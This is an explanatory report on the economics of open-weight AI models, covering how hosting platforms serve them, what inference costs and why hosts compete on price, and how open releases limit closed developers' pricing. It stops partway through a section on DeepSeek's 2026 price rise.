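# Open-Weight AI Models, Competition and the Incentives of Hosting Platforms

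## What open-weight models are and who is paid when one is used

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that other people can download it and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, all from China, are well-known open-weight model families. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, stays on servers that the developer or its chosen partners control, and everyone else pays to use it remotely. Companies sell access to both kinds, often through the same cloud services and to the same customers.

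During training, an algorithm processes vast amounts of text and adjusts billions or trillions of numerical settings, called weights, until the system can predict, and eventually write, humanlike text (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). The finished weights are stored in a computer file, which is several hundred gigabytes for a model the size of Meta's Llama 4, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and can also train it a little further on their own data to suit a particular job.

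Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, or serving the model. Each answer uses expensive chips for a moment, so inference costs money every time, unlike copying ordinary software. Sellers price it per million tokens, which are pieces of text about a word or part of a word long, and they usually charge more for the text the model produces than for the text the customer sends.

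Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest are hard to run. Open-weight models range from under a billion parameters (roughly, the numbers a model learns) to nearly 3 trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). The smallest run on a laptop. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes it as impractical to run locally. Those who can make real use of a model that size are mostly companies with data centres, and many of them want the weights in order to sell access to others.

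### Why open weights are not open source

Journalists and politicians often call these models "open source", a term from software, where it means that programmers get the source code, the form in which they would change the program, and the right to use, modify and share it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has written a counterpart for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

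The developer need not release all of the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of medicine, where the law may allow a company to train on patient records but not to share them. With a detailed description of the data, a hospital could still assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Some people object that anything short of full access to the data compromises transparency and reproducibility. The organisation answers that requiring full access would confine open-source AI to a niche of models that can be trained on freely shareable data.

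Even with that concession, few commercial releases come close to meeting the definition. When volunteers tested it, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute Ai2 passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or carried incompatible legal terms. Little had changed two years later, when none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert, who helped build OLMo, instead treats openness as a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data.

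The missing parts matter to anyone who wants to inspect a model. Without the training data, a bank or hospital cannot trace the model's sources, check them for bias or judge its own exposure to copyright claims, as AI Central points out. The computer scientist James Landay told Krywko that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot examine. But a company that only wants to sell access to a model does not need the training data, only the weights and the software to run them. Publishing the weights is therefore the decisive step for competition between sellers, and "open-weight" is the accurate name for it.

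### The companies in the chain

Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The large cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with these chips and some of their own design. They rent out the computing power and sell ready-made access to models.

Independent inference providers, such as Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten, do a narrower job. They run models, mainly ones that other companies trained, and charge for the answers. They are no longer small. In August 2026 Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's own interface for programmers had handled at the end of March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A hosting platform, or host, is any company that runs models and sells access to them, whether a cloud or an independent provider.

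Customers may reach hosts through a router. The best known, OpenRouter, connects users to hundreds of models from dozens of providers through a single interface, so they can change model or host without rewriting software. The customer is usually a deployer, a company that builds a product such as a customer-support assistant on a model and charges its own users for the product. The developer, which trained the model, may not be among the companies that handle a given request.

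Several of these companies have more than one role. Amazon designs chips, runs a cloud, owns a stake in Anthropic and sells its models, and released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Nvidia trains the Nemotron models, and in September it paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the website from which much of the industry downloads weights. By Gillin's account, the site holds more than 3 million models. The payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion. A host's interest in a model therefore depends partly on what else the host's owner sells.

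### A payment for a closed model

Suppose a deployer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic sets the price and is responsible for the service, while Amazon bills the customer, keeps a commission and passes on the rest. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and Amazon's commission as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Their published revenue figures are therefore not directly comparable.

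In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar that customers spent on Anthropic's models through them, or some $351 million on sales of $2.16 billion. Reuters calculated this from Anthropic's IPO prospectus, according to the financial journalist 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The rate seems to have held since. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A 16% cut of that would be a little under 8% of total revenue, and a source told Axios that deducting the clouds' share would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10%.

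That leaves Anthropic with about $84, from which it must pay for computing. It rents most of its computing from the cloud companies, which own the data centres and GPUs that Claude runs on. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research on future models. Spread evenly over all sales, serving customers takes about $15 of the $100 and research computing about $60. About $9 remains for salaries and everything else.

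This arithmetic gives a rough but fair idea of where the money goes. The commission rate is from 2025, the computing costs are from 2026, and Anthropic may well pay a different amount to serve customers who come through a cloud. Amazon can earn from Claude twice, by taking a commission on sales through its cloud and by charging Anthropic for computing. When Anthropic sells directly, it pays no commission but still pays for computing.

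Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models to businesses through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Other hosts can offer these models only if the developer agrees. A host without such an agreement earns nothing from Claude, because it has no weights to run.

### A payment for an open-weight model

Suppose the same deployer instead spends its $100 on a model from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights under the MIT licence. This permissive licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the work as long as they keep the licence notice. The deployer sends its request to OpenRouter, which passes it to one of the hosts that offer the model, such as an independent provider. The provider sets its own price and receives the money, minus whatever OpenRouter charges. It then pays for electricity and for its GPUs, which it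 has either bought or rented from a cloud. DeepSeek paid to train the model but receives none of the $100.

The same weights can reach the deployer by other routes, and the money changes direction with each:

- If the deployer buys from DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek is the host as well as the developer and keeps the revenue.
- If it buys from a large cloud that runs the model itself, the cloud keeps the whole price, where on Claude it would have kept a commission and a rent. With Ergo, which Amazon sells through its Bedrock service, Amazon is chip designer, cloud, host and developer all at once.
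- If it downloads the weights and runs them itself, nobody charges it by the token. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that customers can do this with Ergo too, on hardware of their own. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model that runs on a desktop Mac, in which case the main payment goes to Apple, once.

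Some developers have begun to use their licences to claim part of the hosts' income. Lambert lists Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open among the models whose terms require inference services above a $20 million threshold to reach a separate agreement with the developer. Smaller services can still host these models without one.

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3 shows one reason a company might publish a model's weights. Moonshot unveiled the model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It published the weights by the end of the month. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that such a release lets other companies distribute the model from their own data centres while Moonshot continues to sell its own subscriptions and access. Moonshot gives up its exclusive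 claim on the model's customers in exchange for wider distribution than it could have paid for.

Any company with enough hardware can sell an open-weight model, subject to the licence, while only the developer and its partners can sell a closed one. The number of outlets can therefore grow quickly. When Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, it offered the weights through Hugging Face, Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft from the start, according to Chen (2026) in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. From then on, Meta could not decide alone what customers would pay to use the model. Hosts that sell identical weights compete largely on price.

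### The main developers in December 2026

The leading developers of closed models are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The main Chinese developers of open-weight models are Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM). In the United States, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines publish weights, as does Mistral in Europe. Some companies release both kinds. OpenAI and Google release smaller open-weight models beside their closed flagships, and Meta went from the open-weight Llama to a closed model, Muse Spark, and back to open weights within 2026. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some way.

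The best closed models remain ahead of the best open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. As of 3 December, a closed model had reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, 93 days earlier, and that of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, 177 days earlier. The gap varies a good deal by task. In the comparisons that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on one public coding test, 77.9 against 75.2, but far lower on Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, 13.1 against 72.6.

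The gap between open-weight and closed models is a few months, and much less for some kinds of work, so many deployers have a real choice between them. How does publishing weights then affect competition between developers, particularly the prices closed developers can charge? And which kind of model does a host gain more from promoting? On a closed model, the host earns a commission and perhaps a rent, and faces few rival sellers. On an open-weight model, it keeps the whole price, but any other host can undercut it.

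## What it costs to serve a model, and why hosts of the same weights compete on price

Rivals can undercut any host of an open-weight model, so the price a host can charge depends on how cheaply a well-run server produces tokens. Hosts pay for servers by the hour and charge customers by the token, which gives a simple formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the server ÷ millions of tokens it serves in that hour

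Suppose a host rents a server for $24 an hour, and the server can produce 10,000 tokens a second. That is 36 million tokens an hour, so at full load a million tokens cost $24 ÷ 36, or $0.67. Few servers run at full load, because demand falls at night and traffic comes in bursts, but the rent stays the same. The cost of a token is therefore the full-load cost divided by the server's utilisation, the share of its capacity that paid requests use. At 44% utilisation a million tokens cost about $1.50, and at 30% they cost $2.22.

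Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how the cost per token falls as a chip handles more requests. The test ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on an Nvidia H100 chip that rents for $6.98 an hour. A million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request a second, $0.79 at ten, $0.37 at 25, and $0.31 once the chip was saturated. Patil also surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% ask only for the model and the number of tokens, so they leave out the request rate, which matters most.

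A host could not realistically sell at the $0.31 cost, because with the chip saturated, half of the requests waited more than two and a half seconds for the reply to begin. To promise that 99% of replies will start within 0.3 seconds and then flow smoothly, a host has to accept fewer requests. This raised the cost by 18% for the small Llama model and 91% for the larger Mixtral model.

### Batching, model size and newer chips

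A busy server costs less per token mainly because it batches requests, working on many at once. To produce a token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory while doing arithmetic with them. It reads the weights once for the whole batch, but the arithmetic grows with each request. If the reading takes 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds per request, the chip needs the same 10 milliseconds to produce one token for a lone request as to produce one token for each of 200 requests. Beyond 200, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so a bigger batch slows every request without lowering the cost per token.

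In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) calculates the best batch size for a simple model on a single chip. Reading the weights from memory takes p × N ÷ B seconds, where N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight and B is the chip's memory speed in bytes per second. The arithmetic for b requests takes 2 × N × b ÷ C seconds, where C is the number of operations the chip does per second. The best batch size is the one that makes these two times equal, which is b = p × C ÷ (2 × B). N cancels out, so the best batch size depends on the chip and the number format but not on the size of the model. A host therefore needs the same number of simultaneous requests to fill a batch whether the model is large or small.

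Hosts can also speed up each reply by spreading the model over more chips, but the chips then spend time communicating. Erdil estimates that serving a large model on many chips costs about three times as much per token at the fastest possible speed as at the cheapest speed.

Larger models need more arithmetic, but less than their total size suggests. The largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of weights and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* listing. Patil found that a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, cost slightly less to serve at full load than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which uses all of its weights for every token. The gap was 12% for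 one pair of models, so the result is only suggestive. Total size still determines how much memory the host needs.

The chip can matter more than either. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of serving DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's older H100 and newer GB200, for a large cloud that owns the chips. The GB200 costs 59% more per hour, but at 54 tokens a second per user it serves a million tokens for $0.082, against $0.59 on the H100. At 100 tokens a second, the costs are $0.11 and $2.18. A host with old chips can hardly match the prices of one with new chips, especially for fast service.

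Better software also lowers the cost of serving a model. A later version of SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* puts the cost of serving V4.1 Flash on Nvidia's B300 chip 56% lower than on 2 October. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, OpenAI attributed this summer's 80% price cut for its small closed model GPT-5.6 Luna to efficiency gains.

### Running a model oneself or paying a host

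A shared host combines the demand of many customers, whose busy hours differ, and spreads its spare servers across all of them. If it keeps the $24 server 80% busy, a million tokens cost it $0.83. It can charge $1.50 and still undercut the $2.22 that a company pays when it runs the same server for itself at 30% load. The company would have to keep its server more than 44% busy to pay less than the host's price.

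Rent is only part of the cost. CueCloud's *Why Open-Source Models Haven't Killed the Big Dogs* estimates the cost of hosting Llama 3.3 70B. Two H100s rent for about $6,000 a month. At full speed they could process 23.2 billion tokens a month, which Together AI would sell for a little over $24,000, so the rental pays for itself at about 25% load. Adding a backup server, half of one engineer's time and $1,500 for storage, monitoring and similar expenses brings the monthly bill to about $24,000. On those assumptions, the company breaks even only if its server runs at full capacity all month. CueCloud is a start-up that wants to sell hosting, and a company that already has engineers and spare machines would pay less. But the costs beyond rent are real, and simple comparisons usually leave them out.

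*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) compares what a company would spend on buying and powering its own hardware with the monthly bill from a paid service. To find how many months the purchase takes to pay off, it divides the hardware cost by the difference between the service's monthly bill and the monthly cost of electricity. The calculation assumes that the machine runs at full capacity for eight hours a day, 20 days a month. That is only 22% of the hours in a month, but few offices would keep a machine fully busy for the whole working day, and a less busy machine takes longer to pay off.

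Self-hosting is cheaper when the volume is large and steady. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that handles about ten million exchanges a year. The estimated serving cost is about $200,000 a year on the company's own hardware, compared with about $6 million for a closed model at list price. The paper claims only a saving of more than tenfold, and its self-hosting estimate covers hardware and power but not staff.

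Much of that saving may come from switching away from the closed model rather than from owning the hardware. The component that directs the assistant makes up to three calls per exchange, each with about 8,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. Many hosts charge $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and at those prices a year of these calls would cost roughly $80,000. That estimate excludes the model that writes the replies, and V4.1 Flash might not suit the job, but a shared host's bill can be low even at this volume.

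Some companies pay more to keep control of their data. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notified customers that some prompts they had sent to its shared service in June and July had leaked. In a survey Mozilla published in September, however, 27% of developers named computing costs as an obstacle to using open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named the difficulty of deploying and scaling them, and paying a host removes much of all three obstacles.

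### Why the price moves towards marginal cost

Nagle and Yue (2025) argue in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that when many companies sell access to the same weights, customers pay for little more than the computing. They compare the price pressure to that in a commodity market. Routers make it easy to switch hosts, so a host that charges far more than its costs can lose its customers to a rival with spare capacity.

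How far competition lowers prices depends on the marginal cost, which is the cost of serving another million tokens. For a host with a half-empty server, this is close to zero because the rent is due anyway. If the $24 server has spare capacity, its host gains from a new customer who pays $0.50 per million tokens, even though the average cost on a full server is $0.67. But the host cannot cover the rent if it sells all its tokens at $0.50. Over time, the price should settle near the full cost of a host with modern chips and well-filled servers, and hosts with older chips or fewer customers lose money at that price.

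Many sellers offer discounts to attract work during quiet hours. DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1 Flash off-peak, and twice as much at peak, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). The host Doubleword charges $0.18 per million output tokens for an earlier version, V4 Flash, if the customer wants the answer at once, and $0.09 if the customer can wait overnight.

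The pressure to cut prices weakens when chips are scarce. If every server is full, the marginal cost of serving another customer includes a new server, and no rival has idle capacity to offer at a lower price. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that start-ups that resell leased cloud capacity are finding it harder to get enough. Prices can also rise. Mozilla records that DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3 and 4.6 times on 16 August, the first increase in list price by a developer of open models.

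### Prices for the same weights

When Z.ai's GLM 5.3 appeared in August 2026, OpenRouter listed a single host, which charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. By late November, OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page listed 49 endpoints, or separate services, for the model, with some hosts running more than one. Of these, 25 charged less than $4.40 for output, 14 charged the same and 10 charged more. The table compares GLM 5.3 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which 25 hosts sell through OpenRouter. The blended prices come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which assume seven tokens of repeated input and two of new input for every token of output.

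| | GLM 5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints on OpenRouter | 49 | 33 |
| Input price per million tokens | $0.07 to $2.10 | $0.05 to $0.45 |
| Output price per million tokens | $1.40 to $6.60 | $0.42 to $1.80 |
| Blended price per million tokens (Artificial Analysis) | $0.12 to $2.52 | $0.07 to $0.37 |
| Largest share of tokens at one endpoint | 31% | 13% |

The blended price of GLM 5.3 varies 21-fold between endpoints, a wide spread for a commodity, but buyers mostly choose the cheaper ones. The endpoint with the lowest average input price handled 31% of GLM 5.3's tokens on OpenRouter, and the 14 cheapest by that measure handled 72%. This is partly because OpenRouter's software considers price when it chooses a host, and OpenRouter's customers may also care more about price than most buyers do. Even so, an endpoint that charged $4.40 for output had the second-largest share,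 at 8.8% of tokens.

List prices can also be a poor guide to what customers pay. AI agents send the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so most of their input repeats text that the host has just processed. A host can save the results of that processing, which is called caching, and charge much less for the repeated text. One GLM 5.3 endpoint lists input at $1.40, but 97% of its input came from the cache and customers paid $0.29 on average. Another lists input at $0.83, but only 17% came from the cache and its customers paid $0.71.

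### What still separates one host from another

Hosts differ most clearly in speed. Artificial Analysis estimates that Supernova's fast GLM 5.3 service finishes a standard test task in 5.6 minutes for $9.85, while DeepInfra takes 26.7 minutes and charges $2.39. A programmer waiting for the answer may well pay four times as much to get it sooner.

Reliability varies just as much. In the same tests, 16 of the 28 endpoints failed no requests, while Baseten's fast endpoint failed 18.9%. Most endpoints accept up to a million tokens of input, but one accepts only 164,000, which rules it out for very long documents.

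Several hosts, including Nebius and Crusoe, run GLM 5.3 with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Rounding lets the chip read the weights faster and fit more of them in memory. When Patil reduced the precision from 16 bits to 8, the H100's peak output rose by 31% for Llama and by about 70% for two mixture-of-experts models. Rounding can also make answers slightly worse, so a cheap 4-bit endpoint may not be quite the same product as a higher-precision one with the same model name.

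Legal requirements narrow the choice of hosts further. A customer who needs OpenRouter to keep GLM 5.3 requests within Europe can choose between two hosts, Inceptron at $3.50 per million output tokens and Mistral at $4.84. The cheapest host elsewhere charges $1.40. Other buyers want a Chinese model without a Chinese host. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, count at least 16 hosts based outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model.

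### Measured costs and margins

DeepSeek gave the first detailed account of a large service's costs in March 2025. Over one day, it had served its V3 and R1 models on an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost $87,072. They processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of them from the cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens, at an average cost of about $0.11 per million tokens. If DeepSeek had charged R1's full price for every token, it would have earned $562,027, leaving 85% after the cost of the chips. Its actual income was much lower, because it charged less for V3, discounted use at night and offered its app for free.

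Costs have since fallen a long way. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* measures long AI agent sessions at 50 tokens a second per user, and puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.024 for GLM 5.2 and 5.3 on AMD's MI355X chip and $0.004 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the B300. Most tokens in such sessions are repeated input, so the fairest comparison is with average input prices on OpenRouter. The cheapest endpoints there charge $0.069 for GLM 5.3 and $0.007 for V4.1 Flash, roughly two or three times the cost, before any income from output. But these costs are for a large cloud that owns its chips and keeps them busy. Hosts that rent chips and have idle hours have much smaller margins, and some may have none.

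The available estimates for independent hosts are lower than DeepSeek's 85%. The research firm Sacra estimates that gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, is about 50% at Fireworks and 45% at Together AI, although most of Together's revenue comes from renting out chips. Erdil found that hosts charged less than twice the rent of their chips in 2024, which would mean a margin below 50%.

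Closed developers keep a larger share of revenue after serving costs than hosts do. Based on figures Kahn reported, serving customers took about 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 50% for a host. The difference largely reflects Anthropic's control over who sells Claude, but research takes most of the revenue left after serving costs. The company made its first operating profit in the second quarter (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*) but returned to a loss in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

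### Models too large for most hosts

All of this depends on many companies being able to run the model. GLM 5.3, with about 750 billion parameters, fits on one server of Nvidia B200 chips with 1,440 gigabytes of memory, and the cloud company Vultr publishes instructions for running it that way. The weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 take up 1,561 gigabytes, so they do not fit on that server.

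*Kimi K3*, a guide to running that model on the widely used serving program vLLM, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X or MI350X, and for several servers to handle real traffic. Hyperstack, a cloud company, got the model running for $64 an hour at its discounted rate for spare capacity, or about $560,000 a year without a backup. Moonshot's own documentation, which the cloud company Spheron quotes, recommends 64 or more chips. Running that many for a year at Hyperstack's rate would cost somewhere between $2 million and $4.5 million.

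A big cloud can spread such a bill over many customers. A small host with a few K3 users has a nearly empty system, and by the formula its cost per token is many times higher. It probably has worse hardware too. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of serving K3 at $0.038 per million tokens on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, and $0.103 on the B300. The best hardware is also hard to get in small amounts. According to Podcast Digest's interview summary, *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on Custom Models, and Building the Inference Cloud*, access to the previous generation of these racks requires a three-to-five-year contract with 20 to 30% of the total paid in advance.

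Publishing the weights of a model this size therefore creates fewer competing hosts than publishing those of a model like GLM 5.3, and K3's licence terms for large hosts reduce the number further.

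## How open weights limit what closed developers can charge

A closed developer has to consider open-weight models when it sets prices, even if few of its customers would ever switch. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. But buyers compare the cost of a whole job, including the cost of bad results, so a closed developer can often charge much more per token than hosts charge for open-weight models.

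### The price ceiling

A buyer will pay at most what the job costs on the best open-weight model, plus the value of the closed model's better results, plus the cost of switching. Expressed as a price per million tokens, with every cost counted per job:

ceiling = (open model's token cost + cost of its extra failures + cost of switching) ÷ millions of tokens the closed model uses

Suppose a job takes 2 million tokens on an open-weight model at $2.50 per million, and 1.5 million tokens on a closed model. A failed job costs the buyer $60, perhaps an hour of an employee's time. The open model fails 20% of the time and the closed one 10%. On the open model, the buyer spends $5 on tokens and an average of $12 on failures, for a total of $17. Failures on the closed model cost an average of $6, so the buyer can spend up to $11 on its tokens before the open model becomes cheaper. Ignoring switching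 costs, the closed developer can therefore charge up to $11 ÷ 1.5, or $7.33 per million tokens, almost three times the open model's price.

If a new open-weight release fails only 12% of the time, the job costs $12.20 on it, and the ceiling drops to $4.13. Halving the open model's token price instead would lower the ceiling only to $5.67. When failures are expensive, a better open model therefore threatens a closed developer more than a cheaper one does. If a failure cost only $2, the closed model's advantage would nearly disappear, and the ceiling with the original open model would be $3.47.

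Switching costs favour whichever model the buyer already uses. If moving would take $15,000 of engineers' time and the buyer expects to run 10,000 jobs, that adds $1.50 per job. The ceiling rises to $8.33 for a customer already on the closed model and falls to $6.33 for one already on the open model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists what makes moving costly, including coding tools built into a company's workflow, access policies for connected software, and tests tuned to one model's behaviour. Even so, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

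The savings from using a cheaper model also depend on how many tokens it uses. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 40% and 50% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 writes more, so running the tests in Artificial Analysis' index cost only 29% less on K3 ($2,437) than on Sol ($3,443). K3 also produced text at about half the speed.

Buyers pay large premiums for closed models. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter traffic from May to September 2025, in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, although open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Some of that difference probably reflects buyers sending their harder jobs to closed models, so it overstates the premium for the same job.

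With a public price list, a developer also cannot charge each customer a different ceiling price for each job. It can instead sell several models, as OpenAI does with Sol, Terra and Luna, charging a high price for hard jobs while still competing for easy ones.

### New hosts, fallbacks and smaller developers

Published weights also let companies enter the market without training a model. A host needs chips, engineers and customers, and it can start selling a leading open-weight model soon after its release, as many did with GLM 5.3. A company entering with its own closed model would first have to pay for research and training, without knowing whether the model would be good enough to sell.

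Open weights also give buyers a fallback if a seller's terms get worse. If a closed developer raises its price or retires a model, its customers cannot buy that model elsewhere. Customers of an open-weight model can get the same model from another host, because the developer cannot take back the weights, and they avoid most of the retesting that a change of model requires.

Smaller developers can start from a released model and pay only for the later stages of training. By DeepSeek's figures, training R1's base model cost an estimated $5.6 million in computing, excluding earlier research, and the reinforcement learning that turned it into a reasoning model cost about $294,000. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a reward signal reinforces successful attempts. Analysts have questioned DeepSeek's figures, and the saving from starting with a released model may be smaller now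 because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The size of the premium depends on the capability gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January to late May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. It measured ability with an index that combines many tests, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

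Epoch's test is lenient, because it treats an open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated resamplings of the test results. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher lengthens the gap to six months. Epoch's estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so there is little sign of open models catching up permanently, though the gap keeps changing. By 1 September, after K3's release, Mozilla found a five-point difference on the same index. Raschka's comparison in early December, which used a different index, put the strongest open model 93 days behind.

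All these figures may understate the gap for a buyer's own work, which is more like a private test than a public one. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

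The gap also varies with the task:

- **Website and interface code.** Mozilla reports that K3 came first on a ranking based on developers' blind votes.
- **Work in a computer's command line.** K3 scored 88.3 on one such test and Sol 88.8.
- **Professional knowledge work.** Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on a scale where, by Tunguz (2026)'s account, a lead of 100 means winning about 64% of comparisons.
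- **Finding several facts in a very long text.** Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.
- **Cybersecurity.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October. The UK government's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Most of the K3 results come from tests that the developers ran themselves.

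Mozilla also compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete in half of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can at any given time. Closed developers compete only with each other on tasks that are too long for open models, and each new open release shifts that range towards longer tasks.

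### What closed developers did to prices

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI was charging $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much, although R1 roughly matched o1, the successor to o1-preview, in mathematics and science. By July 2026 OpenAI was charging $5 and $30 for Sol, a far more capable model. But the price of Anthropic's strongest model rose from $3 and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when R1 appeared to $10 and $50 for Fable 5 eighteen months later. Strong open releases evidently did not stop Anthropic from charging more for a model that was well ahead.

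The price cuts were on cheaper models. On 30 July 2026, two weeks after K3's release, OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model, Luna, by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. DeepSeek launched the official version of its own small model, V4 Flash, the same day, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*. OpenAI cut the price of its mid-sized model, Terra, by only 20%, to $2 for input and $12 for output, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

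Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 5, within days of K3. Both this release and OpenAI's price cuts are consistent with open models limiting what closed developers can charge. A closed developer has to lower its price where an open model does the job almost as well, but elsewhere it can defend its price by widening its lead in performance. The timing alone does not prove that open models caused either move, since large models take months to prepare and OpenAI credited its cuts to more efficient serving.

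### DeepSeek's price rise as a test

DeepSeek had been unusually cheap. It launched V4 Pro in April 2026 at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, with a 75% discount that it made permanent in May, according to Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026). *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the discount set off a price war. Xiaomi cut some of its prices by up to 99%, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices*.

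On 16 August DeepSeek raised its prices and began charging twice as much at peak hours as at other times. The largest increase, 1,100%, applied to repeated input, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices* (2026). Because DeepSeek had published the weights, other hosts were free to undercut it.

The table below weights the prices of repeated input, new input and output 7:2:1, as Artificial Analysis does. DeepSeek's old and new prices come from *DeepSeek Raises Prices* (2026) by APIYI, a reseller. The new prices match those in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

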